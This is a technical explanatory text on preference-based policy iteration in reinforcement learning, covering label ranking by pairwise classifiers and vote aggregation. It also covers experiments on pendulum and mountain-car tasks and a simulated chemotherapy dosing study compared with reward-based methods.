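Both versions need a resettable simulator, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call "a strong prerequisite", and they name learning without one as future work. Comparing recorded runs from different starting states would not replace the simulator, since one run might turn out better only because it began in an easier state.

The procedure also needs many comparisons. With 100 sample states, three actions and ten pairs of rollouts for each pair of actions, a single round requires 3,000. Few people would make that many, so in practice a program has to compare trajectories by a fixed rule, as in the chemotherapy experiment. The user has to state the rule in advance but doesn't have to put numbers on the outcomes.

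Each preference holds only for the policy that the rollouts follow. In the valley task, for example, reversing up the opposite slope to gain momentum can be the right action, but only if the car then drives forward at the right time. If a random policy almost never gets the car out before the cut-off, nearly all the rollouts end in the same failure, and the procedure finds no preference. Under a better policy, the same action in the same state may win clearly. PBPI therefore empties its training set at the start of each round and repeats the comparisons with the new policy.

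## Training a ranker of actions and using it as the policy

Each round of comparisons gives PBPI a list of preferences such as "in this state, a push to the right is better than no push". The list covers only the sample states, often with gaps. A policy needs an action for every state the program might reach, so PBPI uses the list to train a *label ranker*, a model that takes a state as input and returns an ordering of all the actions. The new policy takes the first action in that ordering.

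### Label ranking

A label ranker maps each input to an ordering of k fixed labels. In PBPI the inputs are states and the labels are actions. A training example is an input and one ordered pair of labels, such as "leaning right: push right ≻ no push". The examples for an input don't have to determine a complete ordering, and they may contradict each other.

*Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2008) treats ordinary classification as a special case of label ranking. With k actions, a training example that labels "push right" as the correct class for a state amounts to k − 1 preferences, one for "push right" over each other action. It gives no information about the order of the others.

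In *object ranking*, unlike label ranking, the items have features of their own. A search engine, for example, can use the words on web pages to order a different set of pages for each query. A label ranker has no features for its labels, only their names. It can rank the same actions in a new state, but it cannot rank a new action. Some later rankers can, because they also use features of the actions.

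### One classifier for each pair of actions

The number of possible orderings grows from six for three actions to about 356 trillion for 17, which is too many to treat each ordering as a class. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead used *learning by pairwise comparison* (LPC), which Hüllermeier and colleagues call ranking by pairwise comparison. LPC trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions, so k actions need k(k − 1)/2 classifiers. The classifier for actions i and j learns only from states with a recorded preference between those two.

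Suppose PBPI has compared the three pendulum actions in four sample states:

| Sample state | Recorded preferences |
|---|---|
| leaning far right | right ≻ none, right ≻ left, none ≻ left |
| leaning slightly right | right ≻ left |
| almost upright | no preference |
| leaning far left | left ≻ none, left ≻ right, none ≻ right |

The left–right classifier gets three training examples, and the other two classifiers get two each. API would use only the first and last states, because the second has no clear winner. The difference can be larger with more actions. If two of five actions are equally good and both clearly beat the other three, API gets no training examples from the state, while PBPI gets at least six preferences.

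Any method that separates two classes can serve as the pairwise classifier. Fürnkranz and colleagues used small neural networks for the pendulum and the car, and logistic regression for the chemotherapy simulation. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state and converts it into a value between 0 and 1. Brinker and Hüllermeier later generalised the scheme from pairs to larger groups of labels. With groups of three, each classifier chooses among six orderings.

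### Combining the votes

For a new state, the classifier for actions i and j returns a number f_ij between 0 and 1. A value near 1 favours i and a value near 0 favours j. *Weighted voting* gives f_ij votes to i and the remaining f_ji = 1 − f_ij to j. The total for action i is

F(i) = sum of f_ij over all other actions j

and the ranker orders the actions by their totals. Suppose the three classifiers return f_12 = 0.9, f_13 = 0.6 and f_23 = 0.3. Then:

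- F(1) = 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5
- F(2) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4
- F(3) = 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1

The ranking is 1, 3, 2, and the policy takes action 1.

Hüllermeier and colleagues justify adding up the votes. If each state has a probability distribution over rankings and f_ij is the exact probability that i ranks above j, then the expected position of action i is k − F(i). In the example, the expected positions are 1.5, 2.6 and 1.9. Ordering the actions by votes is therefore the same as ordering them by expected position, and Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that this minimises the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual positions. The rule also matches the Borda count, an election method in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on.

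PBPI doesn't quite meet the assumption, because its classifiers learn only from comparisons that passed a significance test. In the earlier example of three actions that beat each other in a cycle, a beats b in 56% of rollout pairs. But the significant results favour a about four times as often as b, so a well-trained classifier would return about 0.8 rather than 0.56.

The same happens with the other two pairs, so each action's total is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and small errors in the classifiers will break the three-way tie. No distribution over rankings could produce these probabilities. Hüllermeier and colleagues show that probabilities from such a distribution must satisfy f_ij ≥ f_ih + f_hj − 1 for any three labels i, h and j, which limits each probability in an evenly balanced cycle to two thirds. LPC trains its classifiers independently, so nothing enforces this condition, but Hüllermeier and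 colleagues rarely saw violations in their own work.

Voting can also pass over an action that beats every other action. If f_12 = 0.6, f_13 = 0.6 and f_23 = 0.9, action 1 beats both others, but the totals are 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5. Action 2 comes first because it beats action 3 by more than action 1 does. Without action 3, action 1 would win by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding a poor action can therefore change which of the good ones the policy takes.

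Another way of combining the same classifiers avoids this by choosing the ranking with the lowest expected number of pairs in the wrong order, which here is 1, 2, 3. Finding this ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of labels, but it is feasible for a handful of actions. Both methods are designed to produce a good overall ranking, whereas the policy in PBPI uses only the top-ranked action.

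### The complete loop

With the ranker in place, the whole algorithm is:

```
Input: sample states S, a random initial policy π,
       a maximum number of rounds p

repeat
    E ← empty training set
    for each state s in S
        for each pair of actions a, b
            result ← EVALUATEPREFERENCE(s, a, b, π)
            if a is better: add (s, a ≻ b) to E
            if b is better: add (s, b ≻ a) to E
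    train a label ranker on E
    π_new ← in each state, take the ranker's first action
    compare π_new with π and check the stopping rule
    π ← π_new
until the stopping rule applies or p rounds are complete
```

In the first round, rollouts follow random behaviour after the action under test. From the second round on, they follow the previous round's ranker, taking its top-ranked action in each state. Each new ranker learns only from the new comparisons, so ten rounds require ten full sets of rollouts. This is wasteful when the policy has barely changed, since most of the comparisons would give the same result.

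Fürnkranz and colleagues were working on chess when they published the 2012 paper, and suggested adding preferences from annotated games to those from the current policy's rollouts. They expected rollouts with a weak policy to be much less reliable in chess than in games like Go, and hoped the annotations would make up for this.

Unlike exact policy iteration, PBPI can make a policy worse, because the rollouts are noisy and the ranker may choose badly in states between the sampled ones. In the pendulum and car experiments, the program therefore stopped if the policy's performance dropped. It also stopped once a policy met a fixed standard of success, or after ten rounds. Checking performance took another 100 simulated runs for each policy. For chemotherapy, the program stopped when two successive policies differed by less than a set threshold, or after ten rounds. Comparing successive policies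 requires no numerical measure of success, but it cannot detect a policy that has settled on poor behaviour.

### What a ranking keeps and discards

Take the state from the first section in which the pendulum leans to the right. The three kinds of model would learn the following:

| Model | What it learns for this state |
|---|---|
| Q-function | left −0.60, no push −0.35, right −0.05 |
| Label ranker | right, then no push, then left |
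| Classifier | right |

The ranking contains everything the policy needs, plus an alternative if the motor cannot push to the right for a moment.

The ranking discards the differences between the actions' Q-values. In another state, the Q-values might be −0.05, −0.04 and −0.03, which give the same ranking. Choosing the worst action instead of the best loses 0.55 in the first state and 0.02 in the second. Suppose that a push now incurs a one-off penalty of 0.1. With the Q-values, the program can calculate that a push to the right is still worthwhile in the first state but not in the second. A ranker does not provide the values needed for this calculation, so PBPI would have to repeat its comparisons with the penalty included.

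A ranking also cannot show whether any of the actions is good. The top-ranked action may keep the pendulum up or merely delay its fall by a step. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2008), in *Multilabel Classification via Calibrated Label Ranking*, describe this as the lack of a natural zero point. They separated relevant from irrelevant items by adding an artificial label to the ranking to mark the boundary, but PBPI has no such label.

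The vote totals depend on how consistently one action beats another, even if its advantage is tiny. Using them as Q-values could therefore produce a badly wrong estimate of how much return a mistake would lose.

Fürnkranz and colleagues thought the actions ranked second and third would be natural choices for exploration. A common exploration method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that seems best but occasionally picks one at random. If there are 17 actions and the method picks randomly among the other 16 in 10% of steps, it tries each of those 16 in about 0.6% of steps, however bad the action seems. A program with a ranking could use most of these trials on actions near the top. The researchers also proposed picking two actions in a state, comparing them by rollouts and following the better one to the next state.

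In 2012 these were only proposals. PBPI explores by trying every action in the sample states, and it chooses those states without using the ranking. The researchers believed that a program would lose little by exploring with a ranking instead of expected returns, but added that this "needs to be properly evaluated". One reason for doubt is that a ranking doesn't show how much worse the second action is than the first. It could be almost as good, or it could topple the pendulum. A bad trial wastes only computing time in a simulator, but it could cause damage on a real machine.

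### Computing and storage costs

Each recorded preference becomes an example for just one classifier, so training them all takes less time than one might expect. With 100 sample states and 17 actions, there are at most 13,600 preferences, and each of the 136 classifiers gets at most 100. If the time to train a classifier is proportional to the number of its examples, the total time is proportional to the number of preferences.

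For slower learning methods, splitting the data saves time. If training time grows with the square of the number of examples, training one classifier on all 13,600 would take 136 times as long as training 136 classifiers on 100 each. Hüllermeier and colleagues compared LPC with methods that learn a score for each label. On a data set of 2,465 yeast genes with 11 labels, LPC trained in 11 seconds, while the two fastest alternatives took 62 and 344 seconds. On ten data sets, LPC was about as accurate as the best alternative.

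LPC was slower at prediction, taking about 90 milliseconds for a test set of the yeast data, compared with 10 and 1 milliseconds for the same two alternatives. Hüllermeier and colleagues considered these times negligible compared with training time. After the first round of PBPI, however, the program needs a prediction at every step of every rollout. With 100 states, 17 actions, 100 rollouts per action and up to 1,500 steps per rollout, a round can require up to 255 million predictions. A full vote at each step would take up to 35 billion classifier queries.

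The program can usually find the winner without querying every pairwise classifier. In *Efficient Prediction Algorithms for Binary Decomposition Techniques*, Park and Fürnkranz (2012) describe QWeighted, an algorithm that tracks the votes each action has lost so far. At each step, it queries the classifier that compares the action with the smallest loss to the next-best action it hasn't yet been compared with. It stops when the action with the smallest loss has been compared with all the others. Losses can only grow, so no other action can then end up with a smaller loss.

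In the example with f_12 = 0.9, f_13 = 0.6 and f_23 = 0.3, QWeighted might begin by comparing actions 1 and 2, which gives them losses of 0.1 and 0.9. Action 3 has no loss yet, so QWeighted compares it with action 1 next. This raises action 1's loss to 0.5 and gives action 3 a loss of 0.6. Action 1 now has the smallest loss and has been compared with both other actions, so QWeighted selects it without querying the classifier for actions 2 and 3.

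The result is always a winner of the full vote. The number of queries ranges from k − 1, if the winner takes every vote and the algorithm tries it first, to all k(k − 1)/2. Fürnkranz and colleagues give k · log k as the approximate number in practice:

| Actions | Classifiers to store | Fewest possible queries | k · log k (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 20 |
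| 17 | 136 | 16 | 48 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 461 |

In an earlier paper, Park and Fürnkranz found that the number of queries grew almost linearly with the number of classes when the classifiers were well trained. The shortcut finds only the top rank, so a program that also used the lower ranks for exploration would need more queries.

All the classifiers must still be stored, because any of them might be needed in some state. This hardly matters for the pendulum, where a linear classifier for the two state variables has three parameters, so 136 classifiers need only 408 numbers. With 1,000 actions, there would be 499,500 classifiers. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite *Efficient Voting Prediction for Pairwise Multilabel Classification* (Loza Mencía, Park and Fürnkranz, 2010) as evidence that the pairwise approach can handle up to 1,000 labels, but they advise against LPC for very large sets of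 actions.

They recommend LPC instead for tasks with only a few preferences per state, because training then takes little computing time, though accuracy may suffer. When Hüllermeier and colleagues deleted labels at random from the training rankings, all the methods still performed well, but LPC lost slightly more accuracy than the methods that score each label. They suspected that LPC's many separate models need more data.

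In PBPI, the gaps are most common between similar actions, such as pushes at 50% and 62.5% of full force, because rollouts seldom show a clear difference between them. Ranking two such actions in the wrong order usually does little harm. But LPC cannot use their similarity to fill the gap, because it treats the two forces as unrelated labels and trains each pair's classifier only on that pair's examples.

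## Results on the pendulum and mountain car tasks

Fürnkranz and colleagues designed their first experiment to measure how much PBPI gains from states where no action is clearly best, which API discards. Such states become more common as the actions are divided more finely, so they tested the pendulum and mountain car tasks with 3, 5, 9 and 17 actions each.

### Three learners with the same kind of rollouts

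PBPI differs from API in two ways. It trains a ranker instead of a classifier, and it uses comparisons that API throws away. If PBPI does better than API, either difference could be the reason. The researchers therefore added a third learner, *pairwise approximate policy iteration* (PAPI), which combines PBPI's ranker with API's training data. All three learners apply the same t-test to the average returns, but they store different examples:

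- API stores the best action, and only if it is significantly better than every other action.
- PAPI uses the same states as API. In each one, it records that the best action beats each of the other actions, and it trains a label ranker on these preferences.
- PBPI trains the same kind of ranker on every significant difference between two actions.

If one of five actions is clearly the best and the t-test can separate all but one of the pairs among the other four, API stores one example, PAPI stores four preferences, and PBPI stores nine.

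API and PAPI learn from the same winning actions, so any difference between their results comes from PAPI's ranker. PBPI trains the same ranker as PAPI but on more comparisons, which account for any difference between those two.

### Tasks and settings

The pendulum task gave one point for every step the pendulum stayed above the horizontal, without discounting, so an action's average return was the average time the pendulum stayed up. Rollouts lasted at most 1,500 steps. The mountain car task deducted one point per step until the car got out of the valley, with a limit of 1,000 steps. A policy counted as successful if it balanced the pendulum for more than 1,000 steps (100 seconds of simulated time) or got the car out in fewer than 75 steps. Both thresholds come from Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis.

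The versions with more actions divide the original range of forces evenly. For the pendulum, forces range from 50 newtons left to 50 newtons right, and random noise changes each push by up to 10 newtons in either direction. With 17 actions, neighbouring pushes are only 6.25 newtons apart, so the noise can easily reverse their order in a single step.

For the pendulum, the researchers generated sample states by starting it upright and applying up to 100 random actions, and tried again if it fell. For the car, they drew positions and speeds uniformly. API's classifier was the same kind of small neural network as the rankers' pairwise classifiers, with the Weka software library's default settings.

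The number of sample states and the number of rollouts per action were each set to 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200. With three significance levels, this gives 75 combinations. Each learner ran ten times with each combination, or 750 times on each version of each task. The smallest combination needs 300 rollouts per round with three actions, and the largest needs 680,000 with 17.

### Success rates

Fürnkranz and colleagues plotted the share of the 750 runs that had produced a successful policy against the number of simulated steps used. Counting steps is more precise than counting rollouts, because a rollout in which the pendulum soon falls takes much less computation than one that lasts 1,500 steps. The step count excludes training time, during which PBPI has to fit up to 136 classifiers instead of one.

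PBPI's advantage over API and PAPI became clear as the number of actions grew. Their highest success rates fell, while PBPI's stayed roughly constant. PBPI also usually needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. Since PAPI declined along with API, a ranker alone was not enough to prevent the decline, and PBPI's extra comparisons made the difference.

The success rate covers all 75 combinations, including unpromising ones such as ten states with ten rollouts per action. PBPI's steady rate therefore means it worked with about as many combinations for 17 actions as for three. This is useful to someone who doesn't know the right settings in advance, but it doesn't show how far apart the learners would be if each used its best settings.

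### How much each state contributes

The researchers also counted how many sample states each learner could use, and what share of all possible preferences those states supplied. They give these figures for up to nine actions. Multiplying the shares by the number of pairs gives the average number of preferences per sample state, including states that supplied none:

| Task and number of actions | States used by API and PAPI | States used by PBPI | Possible pairs | Preferences per state, PAPI | Preferences per state, PBPI |
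|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 3 | 59% | 74% | 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Pendulum, 5 | 40% | 76% | 10 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Pendulum, 9 | 27% | 78% | 36 | 2.2 | 19.5 |
| Car, 3 | 32% | 45% | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Car, 5 | 23% | 51% | 10 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Car, 9 | 15% | 54% | 36 | 1.2 | 10.1 |

In the pendulum task with nine actions, PAPI obtained 6% of the possible preferences and PBPI obtained 54% from the same number of rollouts. With ten sample states, API would have about three examples for training the whole policy, while PBPI would have almost 200 preferences.

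The extra preferences could come from states that API discards or from comparisons between lower-ranked actions in states that it keeps. The experiment doesn't separate these sources, but the table limits how many preferences the kept states could contribute. If every pair of actions in the 27% of states with a clear winner produced a preference, those states would contribute 9.8 preferences per sample state. PBPI obtained 19.5, so at least about half must have come from states without a clear winner. This estimate is approximate because the learners ran separately and followed different policies after the first round.

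The share of states that PBPI could use rose with the number of actions, from 45% to 54% for the car. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that this happened because the larger sets contain the smaller ones, so PBPI can still find a preference between two of the original three actions when there are nine. But comparing more pairs also gives more chances of a false preference, so some of the extra preferences are probably false. If PBPI tests each pair in both directions at the strictest significance level, 0.025, a state with equally good actions and normally distributed returns yields at least one false preference about 12% of the time with three actions and 57% with nine. Judging by the success rates, these errors probably did little harm.

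### Comparing only two actions per state

PBPI doesn't have to try every action in a state, since two are enough for a preference. The researchers tested this *partial evaluation* with three variants that choose two actions at random in each state. The variants differ only in how many states they may visit. For five actions and a starting point of 100 sample states, the numbers are:

| Variant | States | State-action pairs to simulate | Comparisons |
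|---|---|---|---|
| PBPI, all actions | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| PBPI-1, same number of states | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| PBPI-2, same number of rollouts | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| PBPI-3, same number of comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

On the pendulum with five actions, all the variants had similar success rates for a given number of preferences, and the curves for PBPI and PBPI-3 almost coincided. The other tasks gave similar results. Partial evaluation therefore works, but it wastes simulation because each set of rollouts yields one comparison instead of four.

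PBPI-3 did no better than PBPI with the same number of preferences, which is a little surprising because PBPI-3's preferences came from ten times as many states. Ten comparisons in one state probably overlap, since they all depend on the same five averages, but the overlap seems to have mattered little on these tasks.

Partial evaluation makes more sense when comparisons are hard to obtain and simulations are easy to run, or when the comparisons already exist. A chess annotator, for example, may compare only two or three of the thirty or so legal moves in a position.

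### Whether API had to discard so much

All rewards in this experiment were numerical, and no human judgments were used. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose tasks with numerical rewards because API cannot run without them, and they needed API as a comparison for PBPI. The results show that PBPI makes better use of rollouts than API does, but they are not evidence that PBPI can learn from qualitative feedback.

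The results also depend on how strict API is, since its significance test rejects a state even if either of the two best actions would be a good choice. The experiment doesn't include the obvious control, API without the test, which would label every state with the action that has the highest average return. PBPI's advantage could therefore come partly from dropping fewer states, and not only from learning about lower-ranked actions.

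Some of the results of Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis suggest that API could be less strict. They set a limit δ on the probability that a stored action is not the best, and often obtained good policies for the car even with δ = 0.5. They suggest that the classifier may smooth out some wrong labels. The most important setting was the number of training examples. Below a certain number, none of their algorithms found a good policy.

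#### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2010), in *Analysis of a Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithm*, do without the significance test altogether. Their algorithm, direct policy iteration (DPI), keeps every sample state and gives each action a cost:

cost(s, a) = (highest estimated Q-value in s) − Q̃(s, a)

DPI then looks for the policy with the lowest average loss over the sample states. When the pendulum leans to the right, pushing left, not pushing and pushing right have Q-values of −0.60, −0.35 and −0.05, so their losses are 0.55, 0.30 and 0. When the pendulum is almost upright, the losses are 0.01, 0 and 0.01. DPI can keep this second state because a mistake there hardly affects the average.

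The costs also rank all the actions, so they contain everything PBPI gets from the rollouts, plus the sizes of the differences. If the two best of 17 pushes are almost equally good, DPI gives both a cost near zero and the others higher costs. With numerical rewards, cost-sensitive classification can therefore recover the information that API discards without training a ranker.

Lazaric and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in each round. One part of it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of sample states. Another part comes from noise in the rollouts and shrinks in proportion to 1/√(MN), where M is the number of rollouts per action. The noise cancels out across states, so poor estimates in any one state don't matter much. For a fixed total number of rollouts, the bound is lowest with one rollout per action and as many states as possible. Replacing 200 states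 and ten rollouts per action with 2,000 states and one rollout leaves the second part unchanged and cuts the first to about a third. PBPI cannot use a single rollout per action, because a t-test needs at least two to estimate their spread.

The proof covers tasks with two actions. Lazaric and colleagues outline an extension to more actions, but write that it needs further theoretical and practical work. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method works with 17 similar pushes.

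Gabillon, Lazaric and colleagues (2011), in *Classification-based Policy Iteration with a Critic*, tested DPI on the pendulum and the car and found one rollout per action to be the best choice in every experiment. But they trained the classifier to minimise ordinary classification errors instead of the costs. Their main proposal was to stop each rollout after H steps and add an estimate of the remaining return:

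estimated return = discounted rewards of the first H steps + γ^H · V̂(state after H steps)

Plain DPI counts the remaining return as zero. A reasonable estimate V̂ of that return allows shorter rollouts, which leaves more computation for other states. In some of the experiments, combining rollouts with V̂ did better than both plain DPI and a method that used only a value function. But it requires learning numerical values of states, which PBPI was meant to avoid.

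Researchers still use numerical differences between outcomes as a training signal. For example, *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026), a paper on learning to act in visual worlds, uses gains in score from a shared game state to teach a program which action to choose.

#### Allocating rollouts

Allocating rollouts better recovers less of the lost information. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis keep a pool of states and repeatedly choose one for another round of rollouts. Their most successful rule favours states where the best action seems much better than the second best, or where the program has run few rollouts. With this rule, 180 of 375 runs on the pendulum had found a successful policy after 4,000 samples each, about six times as many as with the original algorithm.

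These tests used three actions, and a state still had to have a clear winner. If returns lie between −1 and 0, their rule accepts the leading action once its lead over the second best is at least

√( ln((k − 1)/δ) / (2c) )

where k is the number of actions and c the number of rollouts per action. With three actions, δ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.3, this takes 17 rollouts per action. With 17 actions and the same lead, it takes 29. But if the lead shrinks to 0.01, as it might between two similar pushes, it takes more than 25,000. The smaller lead matters far more than the number of actions, and no way of choosing states can change it.

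In *Rollout Allocation Strategies for Classification-based Policy Iteration*, Gabillon, Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh instead vary the number of rollouts from action to action. Their method, successive rejects, drops the action with the lowest average return after each phase and divides the next rollouts among the rest. With nine actions and a budget of 90 rollouts, the first action dropped gets four rollouts and the last two get 18 each, whereas equal allocation gives every action ten. They also leave out the significance test and train on every sample state.

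On the pendulum and mountain car tasks, the advantage of successive rejects over equal allocation grew as the number of actions increased from 3 to 100. However, the extra actions differed from those Fürnkranz and colleagues used. For the car, they all repeated "no throttle", and for the pendulum, each behaved like one of the original three, chosen at random. They made the best action harder to find among many poor ones but didn't add close competitors.

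Fürnkranz and colleagues describe rollout allocation as "orthogonal" to their approach, since a search for the best action also produces comparisons between other actions that PBPI could use. This is true of allocating rollouts between states, but successive rejects saves computation by running fewer rollouts of poor actions, which leaves less evidence for ranking them. Anyone combining it with PBPI would have to decide whether a better estimate of the best action is worth more than extra comparisons among the worse ones.

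Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test PBPI against DPI or any of these allocation methods, and no later paper appears to have done so. The published results cannot be used to compare the methods, even though the tasks have the same names, because the experiments were set up differently. For example, Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis discounted later rewards and counted rollouts, while Fürnkranz and colleagues used no discount and counted simulated steps.

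## Outcomes that cannot be put on one scale: simulated chemotherapy

In their second case study, Fürnkranz and colleagues tested PBPI without numerical rewards on cancer treatment, where a drug that shrinks the tumour also harms the patient. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had trained a program to choose chemotherapy doses by giving it points for good outcomes in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009). Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the simulated patients and replaced the points with comparisons.

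### The simulated patient

Two numbers describe a patient: the tumour size Y and the toxicity X, which measures how unwell the patient is. Once a month for six months, the policy chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and the numbers change as follows:

Y_next = Y + 0.15 · max(X, X_0) − 1.2 · (D − 0.5)

X_next = X + 0.1 · max(Y, Y_0) + 1.2 · (D − 0.5)

Here X_0 and Y_0 are the values at the start of treatment. A dose of 1 reduces the tumour size by 0.6 and raises the toxicity by 0.6, while a dose of 0.1 increases the tumour size by 0.48 and lowers the toxicity by 0.48. Through the other terms, tumour size and toxicity each increase the other. Once the tumour size reaches 0, the patient is cured and the tumour never returns. The equations describe a generic cancer.

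The risk of death depends on a hazard rate:

λ = exp(−4 + Y + X)

The probability of dying within a month is 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ is the hazard added up over the month. If Y + X stays at 2 for a month, the risk is about 13%, compared with 31% at 3 and 63% at 4.

Survival depends only on the sum of tumour size and toxicity, so the direct effects of the dose cancel out. Until the tumour disappears, the sum rises by 0.15 · max(X, X_0) + 0.1 · max(Y, Y_0) each month, whatever the dose. After a cure, a low dose reduces toxicity without increasing tumour size. When a cure is within reach, a good plan is therefore to use a high dose until the tumour has gone and then lower it.

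### Eight scores and four thresholds

Zhao and colleagues gave the program these points each month:

| Event during the month | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient dies | −60 |
| Toxicity falls by at least 0.5 | 5 |
| Toxicity rises by at least 0.5 | −5 |
| Toxicity changes by less | 0 |
| Tumour size is 0 | 15 |
| Tumour shrinks by at least 0.5 but remains | 5 |
| Tumour grows by at least 0.5 | −5 |
| Tumour changes by less | 0 |

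If the patient dies, the penalty of −60 replaces the other scores for that month. Zhao and colleagues explain that the penalty is large because most late-stage trials judge a treatment mainly by survival. That is a reason to choose a large number, but not 60 in particular.

The total can be higher for a run that ends in death than for one the patient survives, because the formula awards the 15 points in every month that ends without a tumour. For a patient who starts with tumour size and toxicity both at 0.5, a first dose of 1 removes the tumour and raises the toxicity by 0.65. If the dose is 0.5 from then on and the patient dies in the sixth month, the total is 5 · 15 − 5 − 60 = 10. If the dose is 0.5 from the start and the patient survives, tumour size and toxicity both rise slowly and the total is 0.

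Fürnkranz and colleagues write that Zhao and colleagues noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results. This overstates it a little. Zhao and colleagues call the choice of reward function crucial, but say it is unclear how changing the numbers would affect the treatments, and leave the question for later work.

### Comparing two courses of treatment

The replacement rule needs no points. It compares two simulated courses of treatment like this:

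- If the patient survives only one of them, that course is better.
- If the patient dies in both, they are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one course is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity during the six months and its final tumour size are both no higher.

The last condition is *Pareto dominance*. It leaves two courses incomparable if each is better on one measure.

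For example, suppose a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.05 and a toxicity of 0.30. The equations give these results for three courses:

| Course | Monthly doses | Highest toxicity | Final tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 for three months, then 0.1 | 2.42 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 for four months, then 0.1 | 3.12 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 throughout | 0.46 | 2.06 |

If the patient survives both A and B, A is better, because the tumour disappears either way and A causes less toxicity. A and C are incomparable if the patient survives both. Choosing between them would require deciding how much toxicity a cure is worth, which the rule does not specify.

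Deaths can still produce a preference between A and C. With the hazard taken at the end of each month, the patient has about a 50% chance of surviving A and a 43% chance of surviving C. A wins about 28% of the comparisons and C about 22%, while the other half have no winner. Ten pairs of runs would yield about five wins, and with five wins the sign test finds a preference only if all of them go to the same course.

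In these equations, chance affects only whether the patient dies. Once the policy is fixed and no longer random, all runs that start with the same dose in the same state and in which the patient survives have the same toxicity and tumour size. If two doses give surviving patients incomparable results, more rollouts can distinguish the doses only by the number of deaths.

The rule also includes some medical judgments. It treats death in the first month and death in the sixth as incomparable, although many patients would prefer the extra five months. It counts peak toxicity but ignores how long the toxicity lasts. The researchers wrote the rule themselves, and no doctors or patients took part in the experiment.

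### Training and results

Fürnkranz and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients for training, with starting values drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The policy could choose among four doses: 0.1 (low), 0.4 (medium), 0.7 (high) and 1.0 (extreme). They left out a dose of 0 because doctors commonly continue some chemotherapy to prevent a relapse. In each state, they simulated ten pairs of trajectories for each of the six pairs of doses. Each logistic regression classifier divided the plane of tumour sizes and toxicities with a straight line.

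They then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, along with a policy that chose doses at random and four that each gave a fixed dose. Average peak toxicity was highest with the extreme dose, followed by the high dose, the random policy, the learned policy, the medium dose and the low dose. No policy was better than another on both measures.

The researchers drew the *convex hull* of the four constant-dose policies. Each policy is a point on a graph of average tumour size against average toxicity, and the hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all four points. Every point in the hull is the average result of choosing one of the four doses at random for each patient, with some fixed probabilities, and keeping that dose for the whole treatment.

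The results of Zhao and colleagues can illustrate this, although they measured final rather than peak toxicity. A constant dose of 0.4 gave an average toxicity of 1.22 and an average tumour size of 2.65. A constant dose of 0.7 gave a toxicity of 3.02 and a tumour size of 1.20. Randomly assigning 55% of patients to the first dose and 45% to the second would give an average toxicity of 2.03 and an average tumour size of 2.00.

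In the 2012 experiment, the random policy lay inside the hull, so some lottery over constant doses would do better on both measures. The learned policy lay outside, so no such lottery could beat it on both. For at least one weighting of toxicity against tumour size, the learned policy therefore has a better weighted average than every constant dose. With other weights, a constant dose may be better.

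The journal paper adds a comparison of death rates that the 2011 conference paper lacks. The researchers computed each patient's probability of surviving the treatment under each policy and ranked the policies. The learned policy had the best average rank, and its lead over the others was significant at the 0.05 level in a Nemenyi test, which compares the average ranks of several methods. If each of the 200 patients counted as one trial, a difference of about half a rank would have been enough for significance. But ranks do not show how many more patients would survive, since a policy that raised every patient's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point could get the same top rank as one that doubled it.

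### The missing comparison

Constant doses are easy to beat in this simulation because they continue at full strength after a cure. A policy that merely lowers the dose once the tumour has gone has an advantage over all the stronger constant doses. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not include the program trained on numerical rewards, which was the obvious comparison.

That program had passed similar tests. Zhao and colleagues reported that one version of it gave an average final toxicity of 1.28 and a tumour size of 1.99. The lottery described above gives almost the same tumour size with much more toxicity, and the program's averages also lie outside the hull of Zhao and colleagues' constant doses. The program's patients had a 44% chance of surviving all six months, compared with 38% for the best constant dose. Neither of the 2012 results therefore sets learning from comparisons apart from learning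 with the disputed −60.

The two programs also used different information. Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate Q-function for each month. The PBPI policy used only the current tumour size and toxicity, so it could not treat a patient differently in the last month, when there is no later treatment to prepare for.

Cheng and colleagues say they aim to demonstrate "the feasibility of this approach", and the experiment does so by showing that PBPI can learn a sensible policy even when many pairs of outcomes are incomparable. It doesn't show that the policy is better than one learned from rewards.

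Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, later ran the missing comparison on the same model. Their main alternative learns a reward function from comparisons between whole courses of treatment and then trains a policy to maximise it. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Method | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant dose (0.4) | 19.9% | 2.22 |
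| PBPI | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| Points in the style of Zhao and colleagues | 18.8% | 2.28 |
| 1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Weighted goals, best weights found by search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Reward learned from comparisons of survival | 31.5% | 0.46 |

Survival is much lower than in the 2009 study, even for the constant dose, so only the differences within the table are meaningful. PBPI did slightly better than the point system, but the difference could be due to chance because the point system's results had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. PBPI did clearly worse than the simplest numerical reward, which counts only survival.

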